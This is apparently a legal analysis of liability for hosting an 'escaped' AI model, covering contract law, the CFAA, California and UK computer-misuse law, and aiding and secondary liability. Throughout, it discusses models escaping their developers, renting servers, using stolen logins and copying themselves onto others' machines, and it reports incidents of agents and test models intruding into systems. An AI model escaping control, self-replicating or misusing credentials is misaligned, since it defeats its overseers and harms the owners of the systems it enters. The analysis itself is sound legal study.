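When a model rents a server, the cloud company has an account but may have no customer, because a contract needs at least two parties that can legally make one, and a model can't. The Restatement (Third) of Agency also treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it, not as their legal agent.

Programs can still make contracts for people. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an automated program helped form it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract without human review. Companies have trouble avoiding responsibility for the programs they use. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong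 advice about fares and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to deal with the public, but a developer never asked its escaped model to rent anything, so the developer probably isn't the cloud company's customer. That could change if the developer had given the model a company account to buy computing power for ordinary work, and the model used that account to rent a server for its copy. The cloud company could then reasonably treat the developer as its customer. This might suit the developer, which would owe the rent but could have the server shut down without proving anything about trade secrets.

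An escaped model could also use someone else's identity. OpenAI (2026) reported in a July update that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion used exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data. A service's records would have shown only an ordinary customer. People generally don't owe money on a contract that an impostor made in their name, although a service's terms may hold an existing customer responsible for anything done under their password.

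If a willing helper opens the account, the helper is the customer and owes the rent. Signing "on behalf of" the model wouldn't change this. Under the Restatement, someone who signs a contract for a principal they know can't legally make contracts normally becomes a party to it.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has suggested a way to give software a legal identity. A person would set up a limited liability company, write its operating agreement so that software controls it, and then resign as its last member. Such a company could rent servers, and a developer could sue it. It might not last, because the uniform law on limited liability companies dissolves a company after 90 days without members.

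If there is no customer, the cloud company has nobody to sue for unpaid rent, and its standard terms, such as a cap on its liability or the customer's promise to cover its losses, don't bind anyone. But nobody has a contractual right to keep the server running, so the company can switch it off. The main legal risk is cutting off a real business on a false suspicion, which may breach that business's contract.

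## Computer hacking laws and the host's own machines

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It allows both prosecutions and civil suits against people for entering or damaging computers. Outside thieves usually get weights by breaking into a computer, but a host that runs stolen weights on its own machines normally hasn't broken into or damaged one.

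### The offences

The CFAA protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means any computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. Four of its offences could matter to a host.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | The defendant intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorised access, and so obtained information | One year, or five if the motive was financial gain, the aim was another crime or civil wrong, or the information was worth more than $5,000 |
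| Causing damage by transmitting code | The defendant knowingly caused the transmission of a program, code or command and so intentionally damaged a computer without authorisation | Usually ten years if the losses reached $5,000 or certain other harms followed, and otherwise one |
| Trafficking in passwords | The defendant, intending to defraud, knowingly trafficked in a password or similar information that lets people enter a computer without authorisation | One year |
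| Conspiracy | The defendant agreed with somebody else to commit one of the Act's offences | The same as for the planned offence |

Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying the weights leaves the originals intact, so a thief who only copies them causes no damage in this sense. In a dispute between two coupon websites, a federal judge said that copying data alone is not damage, according to Winston & Strawn's *Federal Judge Dismisses CFAA and Illinois Trade Secret Act Claims*. The thief could still get five years in prison for obtaining information, because frontier weights are worth far more than the $5,000 threshold.

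### What "authorised" means

The Supreme Court explained when a person exceeds authorised access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000, offered by a man who was working with the FBI. Van Buren used his valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access, and he received 18 months in prison.

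The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Barrett described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a computer, or a particular area within it such as a folder. Van Buren could open the database, so his bad motive didn't matter. Barrett reasoned that otherwise an employee who reads the news on a work computer against company policy would be a criminal.

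The Court didn't decide whether a contract can make access unauthorized or only a technical barrier can. The law professor Orin Kerr points out in Lawfare that the Court hints in one footnote that the test is authentication, such as a password check.

An engineer whose job includes opening the weights therefore probably doesn't violate the CFAA by copying them for a buyer, but one who bypasses a block on the folder does. The licensees behind the LLaMA and Mistral leaks had received their files lawfully, so those leaks may not have involved hacking. The same rule could protect someone who administers an employer's AI chips and willingly installs an escaped model on them, because that person has misused the chips but hasn't broken into them. Intentionally disrupting the employer's own work could still be a crime.

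### Receiving the weights

In *Role Models America, Inc. v. Jones* (2004), a federal court in Maryland considered a case against a recipient of data from another person's computer. Role Models, which ran a military-style academy for high school dropouts, alleged that its former principal, Jimmie Jones, had taken confidential data and used it in a doctoral dissertation at Nova Southeastern University. In June 2002, about a year before Jones was due to graduate, Role Models' lawyer told the university where the data came from. Role Models then sued both Jones and the university.

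Judge Blake dismissed the CFAA claim against the university. She held that receiving information, "even with notice of its source", is not accessing the computer it came from. Role Models also argued that Jones's computer had become a "clone" of its own, so opening his files amounted to entering its system. Blake rejected this too, partly because only Jones's permission mattered for access to his computer, and he had presumably allowed the university to see his work.

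This is one trial judge's decision, but *Van Buren* supports it by treating access as entry into a computer system. The government also conceded in *Van Buren* that the ban on exceeding authorised access doesn't cover later misuse of the information. So a cloud provider that keeps running stolen weights after being notified doesn't commit a CFAA offence by that alone. Neither does a reseller who buys them from a hacker after the break-in, because the Act doesn't criminalise receiving what a hacker took.

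A warning letter can matter under the CFAA only if the recipient is using the sender's computers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power Ventures had no authorisation to keep entering Facebook's systems after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that Facebook's users had willingly shared their logins with the company. A host needs no permission from the developer to use its own machines, so the developer has nothing to revoke. But a host whose software keeps calling a model on the developer's servers after such a letter is in much the same position as Power Ventures.

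In *Role Models*, Judge Blake let the trade secret claim continue because the university arguably had reason to know about the misappropriation once it had read the lawyer's letter.

### Taking part in the removal

Blake said the case would have been different if Jones had been acting for the university. She cited an earlier dispute in which a storage company got a competitor's employee to email it trade secrets before the employee changed jobs. A reseller that hires a hacker to steal a particular model could likewise be responsible for the break-in, and their agreement is itself a conspiracy. Copying the files may take hours or days, and someone who offers storage during that time could also join the conspiracy.

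A willing helper who plans an escape with only the model is probably not a conspirator, because a conspiracy needs at least two people. The CFAA defines a person as an individual, a firm or one of several other organisations, and ends the list with "legal or other entity". Courts usually read such a phrase as covering only things similar to the items before it, so it probably does not include a model.

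Prosecutors could instead treat the model as the helper's tool. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a customer who gives Perplexity's AI agent a task on Amazon's website is the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). By the same reasoning, a helper who tells a model to break out of the developer's system has accessed that system. The argument is much harder to make against a helper who only has a server waiting, because that helper gave no such instruction.

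### When the hosted model attacks other computers

A hosted model could also break into other people's computers. The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), which concerned the worm that Robert Morris released in November 1988. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how weak network security was. He released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. It spread by exploiting flaws in two common programs, abusing trust between machines and guessing passwords.

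Morris didn't want to crash anything. He programmed the worm to check each computer for an existing copy and skip it if it found one. Because administrators might fake that result, he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and machines failed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm. Morris got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

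The law at the time covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and so caused at least $1,000 in losses. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the losses. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that they only had to prove he intended the access. His accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley didn't help him either, because he had built the worm to enter computers where he had no account.

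Congress has since split the offence by state of mind. Intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison. If the defendant intended only the access, the maximum is five years for reckless damage that causes enough harm, and one year for damage and loss caused neither intentionally nor recklessly.

A willing helper who puts an escaped model online so that it can copy itself onto strangers' servers is in much the same position as Morris, even if the helper hopes nobody is harmed. A helper who expects the model to stay on one server doesn't intend any break-in, and the Second Circuit noted that Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude mistaken, inadvertent or careless access.

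The hardest case is a helper who turns the model back on after watching it break into two other machines. A jury could infer that the helper intended further break-ins, although knowing that they will probably happen isn't the same as intending them. The helper could point out that Morris wrote his worm's instructions for spreading, whereas the model chooses its own targets. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

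Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company might be liable for recklessness if it switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. They had OpenAI's tests in mind, but a host could do the same. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and prosecutors must still prove that somebody intended the access. One of their precedents, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), concerned a software update that allegedly damaged cars. Porsche intended to send the update to those cars, whereas a careless host may not intend its model to access any other computer.

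Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. A host that makes the same mistake would have a good defence under the CFAA. It might still face an investigation, because a June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack.

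If one of the reseller's subscribers uses the stolen model to attack somebody, the Perplexity ruling suggests that the subscriber is the hacker. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court limited its decision to the facts before it. In its summary of a Law360 article on the case, Ropes & Gray says liability may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the other company's servers. A reseller whose agents connect to targets from its own servers is therefore at greater legal risk than one that only returns text.

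### Supplying passwords

Under the CFAA, a person traffics in a password by transferring it to someone else, or by getting control of it in order to do so. The offence fits criminals who resell stolen access to AI services. It can also support a civil suit. Crowell & Moring's *California Court Recognizes Narrowly Drawn CFAA Claim Against Traffickers of Access Credentials* (2013) describes a case in which a court allowed Oracle to pursue such a claim over logins for its technical support websites. A reseller that gives its subscribers logins for its own servers isn't trafficking, because it has the right to let people into those machines.

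If a willing helper gives an escaped model the login for a university's computing cluster, charging the helper with sharing the password could be difficult. The model may not count as another person, and a helper who wanted only to keep it running could deny any intent to defraud. Prosecutors would probably do better to charge the helper with the intrusion itself, since the helper supplied the password to let the model in.

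### The civil claim

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a CFAA offence can sue the offender if the losses reach $5,000 within a year or the offence involved certain other harms, such as physical injury or a threat to public safety. Loss covers the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing the system, plus revenue lost because of a service interruption. A developer that hires investigators after a break-in will easily pass $5,000, but it has to explain its losses. One of the coupon websites lost because it never explained what it had done about the intrusion or what that had cost.

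The value of the weights probably doesn't count as damage or loss under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the Act's definitions of those terms focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A developer that wants to recover its lost profits or the host's earnings has to sue under trade secret law.

A civil suit must be filed within two years of the act or of the discovery of the damage, a year less than under the DTSA. Since copying may not qualify as damage, a cautious developer would count from the date of the theft.

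### California's broader law

One of the suits against OpenAI relies on section 502 of the California Penal Code, which covers anyone who knowingly gains access and, without permission, takes, copies or uses "data from a computer". According to Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California*, the Ninth Circuit has held that the access doesn't have to be unauthorised, because the section punishes unauthorised taking or use. California's state courts are divided on this. If the Ninth Circuit is right, an engineer who copies weights with a valid login can violate section 502 without violating the CFAA.

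A developer could go further and argue that the section covers a host's use of its own machines. The definition of access includes causing a computer to process data, which the reseller does whenever it runs the model, and the section does not require the computer to belong to somebody else. The reseller would answer that "data from a computer" means data from the computer that the defendant accessed without the right to take it. The reseller's reading seems better. The section lets the state confiscate a defendant's computer for storing illegally obtained data, and it would be odd to mention storage only in that provision if running or keeping such data were already an offence.

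Section 502 also covers a person who knowingly and without permission helps to provide a means of accessing a computer in violation of the section. This could apply to a willing helper who supplies a server for the model's attacks. A first violation that causes no injury carries a fine of up to $1,000, but the maximum rises to three years in custody if checking the system costs the victim more than $5,000. The section also prohibits introducing a "computer contaminant", which includes self-replicating instructions designed to consume a computer's resources. Frontier models are not designed to do that, but someone might design a program that directs a model to do it.

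Owners of data can sue under section 502 without showing $5,000 in losses. They must sue within three years of the act or the discovery of the damage, whichever is later. The court can award legal fees.

### British offences

Section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to anyone who makes a computer perform a function to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. That computer can be the defendant's own, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

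Section 17 of the Act defines access to include copying or running a program. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control that kind of access to the program or data and doesn't have consent from someone who is. Unlike the American offences, which depend on permission to enter a computer, this offence depends on permission to use the programs or data on it. Read literally, it could cover a reseller that runs stolen weights on its own server without the developer's consent.

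That reading would also make anyone who knowingly runs pirated software guilty of hacking, which Parliament is very unlikely to have intended. A court would more likely hold that the owner of a computer is entitled to control access to the files on it. No court seems to have decided this question for stolen weights.

Section 3A covers hacking tools, for which the CFAA has no specific offence. It applies to anyone who supplies a program or data believing it is likely to be used for a hacking offence, or who obtains it intending such a use. The maximum sentence is again two years. Possession alone isn't an offence, and the Crown Prosecution Service says a supplier who merely suspects misuse isn't guilty.

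Prosecutors also have to consider whether the tool's maker built it solely for hacking, whether people use it widely for legitimate purposes, and whether the supplier posted it openly or gave it only to vetted professionals. A repository offering a general-purpose model would probably be safe because the model has so many ordinary uses, even though one of several thousand downloaders may well use it to hack. Offering a version retrained and advertised for hacking would be much riskier. Whether the weights were stolen makes no difference under section 3A.

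### The hijacked firm

Under all these laws, the hijacked firm begins as a victim. An escaped model that takes up its chips makes them less available, which is damage under the CFAA, and the firm will have to pay for an investigation. But the firm has difficulty finding someone to sue. It can sue a willing helper who sent the model out to spread. If the model left on its own, though, the firm would have to show that someone at the developer intended the access, and the CFAA rules out civil suits for negligent software design.

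A defendant might argue that the firm had left access open, for example by putting a program on the internet with no password. But using an open program to take over a machine is very different from reading a public web page. The Second Circuit ruled against Morris partly because he used the mail program in a way unrelated to its intended function.

A firm that finds the model and leaves it running still isn't hacking anybody, because the program is using the firm's own chips. But the firm weakens its own claim, because it may now have authorised the model's presence and can hardly recover for disruption it chose to accept. If the model goes on to attack others from the firm's machines, the firm's failure to stop it is probably not access under the CFAA, since criminal law seldom punishes inaction without a specific duty to act. The firm's engineers lose that protection if they give the model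 passwords to outside systems or help it reach new targets.

If the engineers trace the model to a copy on another company's server, they could themselves violate the CFAA by logging in without that company's permission, even just to delete the copy. The Act makes an exception for authorised investigations by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not for victims, including a developer trying to destroy its own stolen weights.

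## Helping someone else break the law

A cloud company that rents chips to someone who stole model weights helps the thief, because a model can't run without chips. It does so without hacking anyone, and probably without using the weights itself. Criminal and civil law both impose liability for some kinds of help, but rarely just because the helper knew what the thief was doing.

### Accomplices, conspirators and accessories

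Federal prosecutors have three main ways to charge a helper. The table gives the maximum prison term for each if the main crime is theft of trade secrets under section 1832.

| Charge | What the helper must know | What the helper must intend | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting | The facts that make the other person's conduct a crime, early enough to back out | To help the crime succeed | 10 years |
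| Conspiracy | The basic aim of the plan | To join the plan and have somebody carry it out | 10 years |
| Accessory after the fact | That the other person has committed a crime | To help that person avoid arrest, trial or punishment | 5 years |

The Supreme Court explained aiding and abetting in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Rosemond and two companions went to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired several shots. Witnesses disagreed about who fired. Prosecutors argued that even if it wasn't Rosemond, he had aided and abetted the crime of using a gun in a drug deal.

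The Court required an act that furthers the crime and an intent to facilitate it. The act can be small and need only help with part of the crime, so Rosemond's role in the drug deal met the act requirement even if he never touched the gun. Renting a thief the machine that holds stolen weights would easily qualify as such an act.

An accomplice's intent has to cover the whole crime. The Court repeated Judge Learned Hand's formula that an accomplice takes part "as in something that he wishes to bring about". But it held that a person who actively joins a criminal scheme, knowing what it involves, intends the crime. A getaway driver who wanted to rob a shop, but went along when the others chose a bank, intends the bank robbery. The Court set aside the decision against Rosemond because the trial judge hadn't told the jury that Rosemond needed to know about the gun early enough to walk away.

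A cloud company usually learns that weights are stolen after it has rented out the chips, so it isn't an accomplice for the months before it knew. But it can end the rental once it knows, whereas someone surprised by a gun in the middle of a drug deal may be unable to leave. Because the company can't aid a theft that was over before the customer opened an account, prosecutors would have to argue that it aided the customer's possession of the weights, which is a crime for as long as the customer keeps them.

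The notified cloud provider's best defence comes from a footnote in *Rosemond*. The Court said it was not addressing people who only incidentally facilitate a crime, and gave the example of a gun shop owner who knows that a customer is a criminal but doesn't care how he will use the gun. It expressed no view on whether such a seller could be guilty. A company that believes the developer's letter and keeps serving the customer at its normal rates is in almost the same position.

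Conspiracy requires an agreement, which a jury can infer from how people behave. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants supplied sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. The Supreme Court held that this alone didn't make them part of the distillers' conspiracy, even if they knew what the buyers were making.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints the Court's recent summary of the case. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, or 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though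 the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

The Court also noted that morphine is a restricted drug, so a huge order of it is more suspicious than a huge order of sugar. Chips rented inside the United States are more like sugar, because many honest businesses need thousands of them. Large customers also routinely get discounts. A discount offered to keep a customer after the developer's letter arrived would be much better evidence of an agreement than a routine one.

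Joining a conspiracy can be riskier than aiding a single crime. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a conspirator can be guilty of foreseeable crimes that other members commit to carry out the plan.

An accessory after the fact must be trying to help the offender escape justice. A cloud company that keeps a stolen model running is helping its customer make money, which does not meet that test. If the company wipes the access logs or warns the customer that the FBI has been asking questions, it will have trouble arguing that it had another purpose. Concealing a known federal felony is also a crime, called misprision, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. But courts require an active step to hide the felony, so a company that only fails to report its customer is not guilty of misprision.

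### Civil liability for services open to everyone

In civil cases, courts often start from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch was a prolific burglar, and Linda Hamilton, who lived with him, kept the books and handled the income from the goods he stole. During one burglary, Welch killed a doctor, Michael Halberstam. A federal appeals court held Hamilton liable for the death even though she hadn't known about that burglary. She knew she was helping with some kind of criminal business, and violence was a foreseeable part of it.

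The Supreme Court applied *Halberstam* to internet companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An ISIS gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They relied on a 2016 statute that covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism by knowingly providing substantial assistance. Congress named *Halberstam* in the statute as the model to follow, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains. The relatives argued that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and failed to remove its accounts.

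The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, according to Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023). Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a claimant who shows less of one must show more of the other, according to Tomaszewski's analysis for the Charity & Security Network. A court might accept weaker evidence of knowledge if someone built a thief a custom server for a stolen model, but it would want very strong evidence of knowledge if they sold the thief electricity.

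ISIS had used the platforms on the same terms as more than a billion other people, and the companies had given it no special treatment or encouragement. The Court also found that companies have no general duty to cut off customers they discover are using a service for illegal ends. It left open the possibility of liability for a company that provides its service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. According to Mayer Brown (2023), claimants had been using the same statute against many ordinary businesses, including banks, energy companies and drug makers. This helps explain why the Court worried about drawing the line too broadly.

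A cloud provider that has been notified is more closely involved in the wrong than Twitter was. It knows which customer has the weights, and its chips run them, whereas the relatives couldn't connect the platforms to the planning of the attack. But the provider still treats that customer like any other.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court was even more protective of ordinary sellers. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding dealers who sold guns to traffickers supplying Mexican drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most such suits, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers were accomplices in illegal sales. It argued that they knowingly supplied rogue dealers, imposed too few controls on their distributors and designed guns that appealed to the cartels.

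The Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against the manufacturers. Justice Kagan wrote that aiding and abetting usually concerns specific wrongful acts, that failing to stop somebody rarely counts without a duty to act, and that routine business doesn't become a crime just because it occasionally helps a criminal. Mexico hadn't identified the rogue dealers or any particular illegal sale. The manufacturers also sold to independent distributors, not directly to the dealers.

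A developer that names the account and proves its case avoids those weaknesses. But Kagan added that it was "far from clear" whether selling to known rogue dealers on the same terms as everyone else could ever be aiding and abetting. If it can't, a cloud provider that receives the developer's letter isn't liable either, however good the letter is. She did list *Direct Sales* as an example of conduct that would be enough.

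State courts can be stricter. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court said that ordinary banking transactions can be substantial assistance if the bank actually knows they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong. The claim failed because the complaint didn't adequately allege such knowledge. A developer could argue that the same rule applies to a cloud provider that has been told it is hosting stolen weights, but California's trade secret act may bar the claim.

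### Whether trade secret law covers helpers

Section 2 of Title 18 makes it a crime to aid and abet any federal crime. Federal civil law has no equivalent. In *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), bond buyers lost money when the public authority that issued the bonds defaulted. Central Bank was supposed to protect the bondholders' interests but had delayed an independent review of the land that secured the bonds, and the buyers sued it for aiding a securities fraud. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the bank because the securities statute prohibited fraud and did not mention aiding it. Under the decision, a right to sue wrongdoers doesn't normally include a right to sue their helpers unless Congress has provided one.

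The DTSA has the same gap. It lets owners sue for misappropriation, which it defines as acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, but not as helping someone else do so. Congress knew how to cover helpers when it wanted to. The EEA's criminal provisions cover conspiracy, and the terrorism statute in *Taamneh*, which Congress passed four months after the DTSA, covers both aiding and conspiracy.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Maryland rejected an aiding and abetting claim that Aarow Electrical Solutions had brought against Tricore Systems and National Technology Integrators under the DTSA and Maryland's trade secret act. *US judge clarifies* (Ritti, 2025) reports that the judge held that neither act lets a private party sue for aiding and abetting. Aarow had called this a new question in Maryland's federal court. Its claims that the two companies had themselves misappropriated its secrets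 went ahead.

No federal appeals court seems to have settled whether the DTSA covers helpers, and courts have disagreed about secondary liability under the state acts. In *Newport News Industrial v. Dynamic Testing* (2001), a federal court in Virginia accepted that an employer can be liable for an employee's misappropriation under ordinary agency rules. Indiana's highest court held the opposite in *Infinity Products v. Quandt* (2004), because the state act already specifies what a defendant must know. Developers can point to the DTSA's seizure procedure, which applies to people who conspired to misappropriate a secret by improper means. Congress would be unlikely to allow a seizure from a conspirator whom nobody could sue. This is a reasonable argument that the DTSA covers conspirators, but it doesn't help much against a cloud company that never agreed to take part in the misappropriation.

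The developer could instead try a common-law claim, for example that the host helped an engineer betray their employer. The DTSA doesn't displace state law, but the UTSA displaces common-law trade secret claims, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026 Comparisons* points out. The UTSA doesn't affect contract claims, criminal penalties or civil claims that aren't based on misappropriation. Many courts, including California's, hold that the UTSA displaces any claim based on the same facts as the misappropriation, even if the information turns out not to be a trade secret. Others hold that it displaces a claim only if the information is a trade secret.

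A claim in California that a cloud company helped an engineer copy weights would probably fail for this reason, because it rests almost entirely on the copying. A claim that the company helped the engineer steal customers might survive. New York has not adopted the UTSA, so a developer there has a better chance of bringing a common-law claim against a helper.

### *Cox v. Sony*

The Supreme Court's most recent decision on helpers' liability is *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, issued on 25 March 2026. More than 50 record labels sued Cox, a large internet provider, in 2018 because its subscribers were sharing pirated songs. The labels hired companies to monitor file-sharing networks and report each infringing subscriber's internet address to Cox. An address doesn't identify the person using a connection, which a whole household may share.

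Cox warned subscribers, suspended some and, in rare cases, closed their accounts. It closed 32 accounts for infringement in two years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. That is about one for every 5,100 notices it received.

A jury found Cox liable for contributing to the infringement and for profiting from infringement it could have controlled (vicarious liability). It awarded $1 billion for more than 10,000 songs, or just under $100,000 each. The appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whether or not they pirated music, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The court upheld the finding of contributory liability and ordered a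 new trial on damages. Cox said the new trial could cost it as much as $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026).

All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company isn't liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The company must intend its service to be used for infringement, which a copyright owner can prove in only two ways.

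The copyright owner must show either that the company induced the infringement or that it tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no other substantial or commercially significant use. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), an inducement case, the makers of file-sharing software had marketed it to former users of Napster, a music-sharing service notorious for piracy. Under the second rule, the Court held in 1984 that Sony wasn't liable for selling video recorders, because people could also use them lawfully to record a programme and watch it later. Neither rule made Cox liable, because it had discouraged piracy and never advertised its service for it, and people use the internet for many lawful purposes.

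Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox had not intended to help its subscribers infringe, but she objected to limiting secondary liability to two categories. Earlier decisions had left room for other theories, such as common-law aiding and abetting, and she thought the majority had ruled them out without a good explanation. She warned that internet providers now had little reason to act against piracy, even if they knew about it.

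### From copyright to trade secrets

*Cox* is not binding in a trade secret case, but cloud companies will cite it. Neither the Copyright Act nor the DTSA mentions secondary liability, and Thomas reasoned that Congress usually says so when it wants to impose it. The argument is stronger for the DTSA in one respect. Courts had recognised secondary liability for copyright infringement long before the current act, so Thomas had precedents to preserve, but the DTSA dates from 2016 and has no such history. Cloud computing is also at least as useful for lawful purposes as an internet connection, so the notified cloud wouldn't be liable under either route in *Cox*.

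There are good reasons to distinguish the cases, though. Cox only carried data. Holland & Knight's *What The Supreme Court Ruling In Cox. v. Sony Means* (2026) emphasises that the decision doesn't cover defendants accused of hosting, copying or distributing the material themselves. A model repository hosts and distributes the weights. A cloud company stores and runs them, even if its customer decides what to do with them.

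Cutting off a household's internet could also punish people who had never pirated anything, whereas a cloud company can usually shut down one customer's machines without affecting anyone else. Delay also does more harm to a trade secret than to a copyright, because widely shared weights may no longer be a secret, while a song stays under copyright however many people copy it. These differences would be a sensible reason for Congress to give hosts a duty to act on notice, but it isn't clear that a court could invent one under the DTSA.

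*Cox* probably makes a cloud company that has been notified about the weights safer from secondary liability in federal court. It doesn't change the rules on direct misappropriation, so developers have more reason than before to argue that a cloud company uses the weights by running them. A cloud company that takes a share of its customer's income would also differ from Cox, which charged a flat fee.

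### Hosts built for criminals

Some hosting companies make their intentions obvious. A "bulletproof" host rents servers to criminals and promises to ignore complaints and police requests (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*).

Aleksandr Grichishkin, a Russian, helped to found and run a bulletproof hosting service whose customers attacked American companies and banks between 2009 and 2015. They used its servers to spread malware such as Zeus and SpyEye, which stole banking passwords, and caused or attempted to cause millions of dollars in losses. Grichishkin pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy, which means agreeing to take part in an organisation that commits a pattern of crimes. In December 2021 Judge Denise Page Hood in Michigan sentenced him to 60 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Russian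 Man Sentenced for Providing ‘Bulletproof Hosting’ for Cybercriminals*.

Because Grichishkin pleaded guilty, the judge didn't have to rule on his intent, but the facts behind the plea left little doubt about it. His organisation advertised on forums for cybercriminals and registered its servers under false or stolen identities. Grichishkin told staff to "resolve" complaints by moving the customer's data to new domains and addresses that nobody had flagged. The organisation also watched the lists that security companies use to block criminal servers, so it could move its customers in time.

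Two employees also went to prison. Aleksandr Skorodumov, a systems administrator who helped customers get better results from their malicious programs, got 48 months. Pavel Stassi, who did marketing and opened accounts with false personal details, got 24 months, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Sentenced for Providing “Bulletproof Hosting” for Cybercriminals*. An engineer at a company that specialised in hosting stolen models could not rely on a junior job to protect them. Theft of trade secrets can support a racketeering charge, so prosecutors could use the same approach against such a company.

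Prosecutors have also charged hosts with aiding and abetting. An indictment unsealed in Ohio in July 2026 accuses three Russians and two companies, Media Land and ML.Cloud, of conspiring to commit and to aid and abet computer fraud, among other crimes. According to the Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, criminal groups used the companies' servers to target 42 victims in 21 states. The United States had already sanctioned all five defendants. They have not been convicted, and a trial seems unlikely as long as they stay in Russia.

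A case from October 2026 shows how a host can go beyond ignoring notices. The FBI seized the website of Virtualine, which had allegedly kept serving a forum that sold sexual images of children after police in Germany, Canada and Australia complained. Prosecutors allege that it also helped the forum build a new website for its customers' files, according to the Justice Department's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). Virtualine advertised a plan for customers whom the police had asked about, in which it would move their servers to a shell company and switch them back on. A court would easily distinguish this conduct from that of a cloud company that takes three weeks to answer a letter.

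### The notified cloud, the reseller and the willing helper

If the notified cloud company only keeps the account open, a conviction for aiding and abetting seems unlikely. The company has the necessary knowledge or is wilfully blind, but prosecutors would have to persuade a court that continuing an ordinary rental is active participation, and both *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* suggest that it isn't. The risk grows quickly if employees do anything special for the customer. Suppose a sales manager reads the letter, moves the account to another region under a new name and advises the customer to encrypt everything. The manager has done roughly what Grichishkin's staff did, and the company could be guilty too, because federal law generally holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

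Prosecutors don't usually need these rules against the reseller, because it acts for itself. The rules matter if the evidence of its own dealings is weak or if it worked with others. A single purchase doesn't normally make a buyer part of the seller's conspiracy. But if the reseller asks the broker to get the developer's next model, it is encouraging another theft, and if the broker agrees, the two have formed a conspiracy before anyone has accessed the files.

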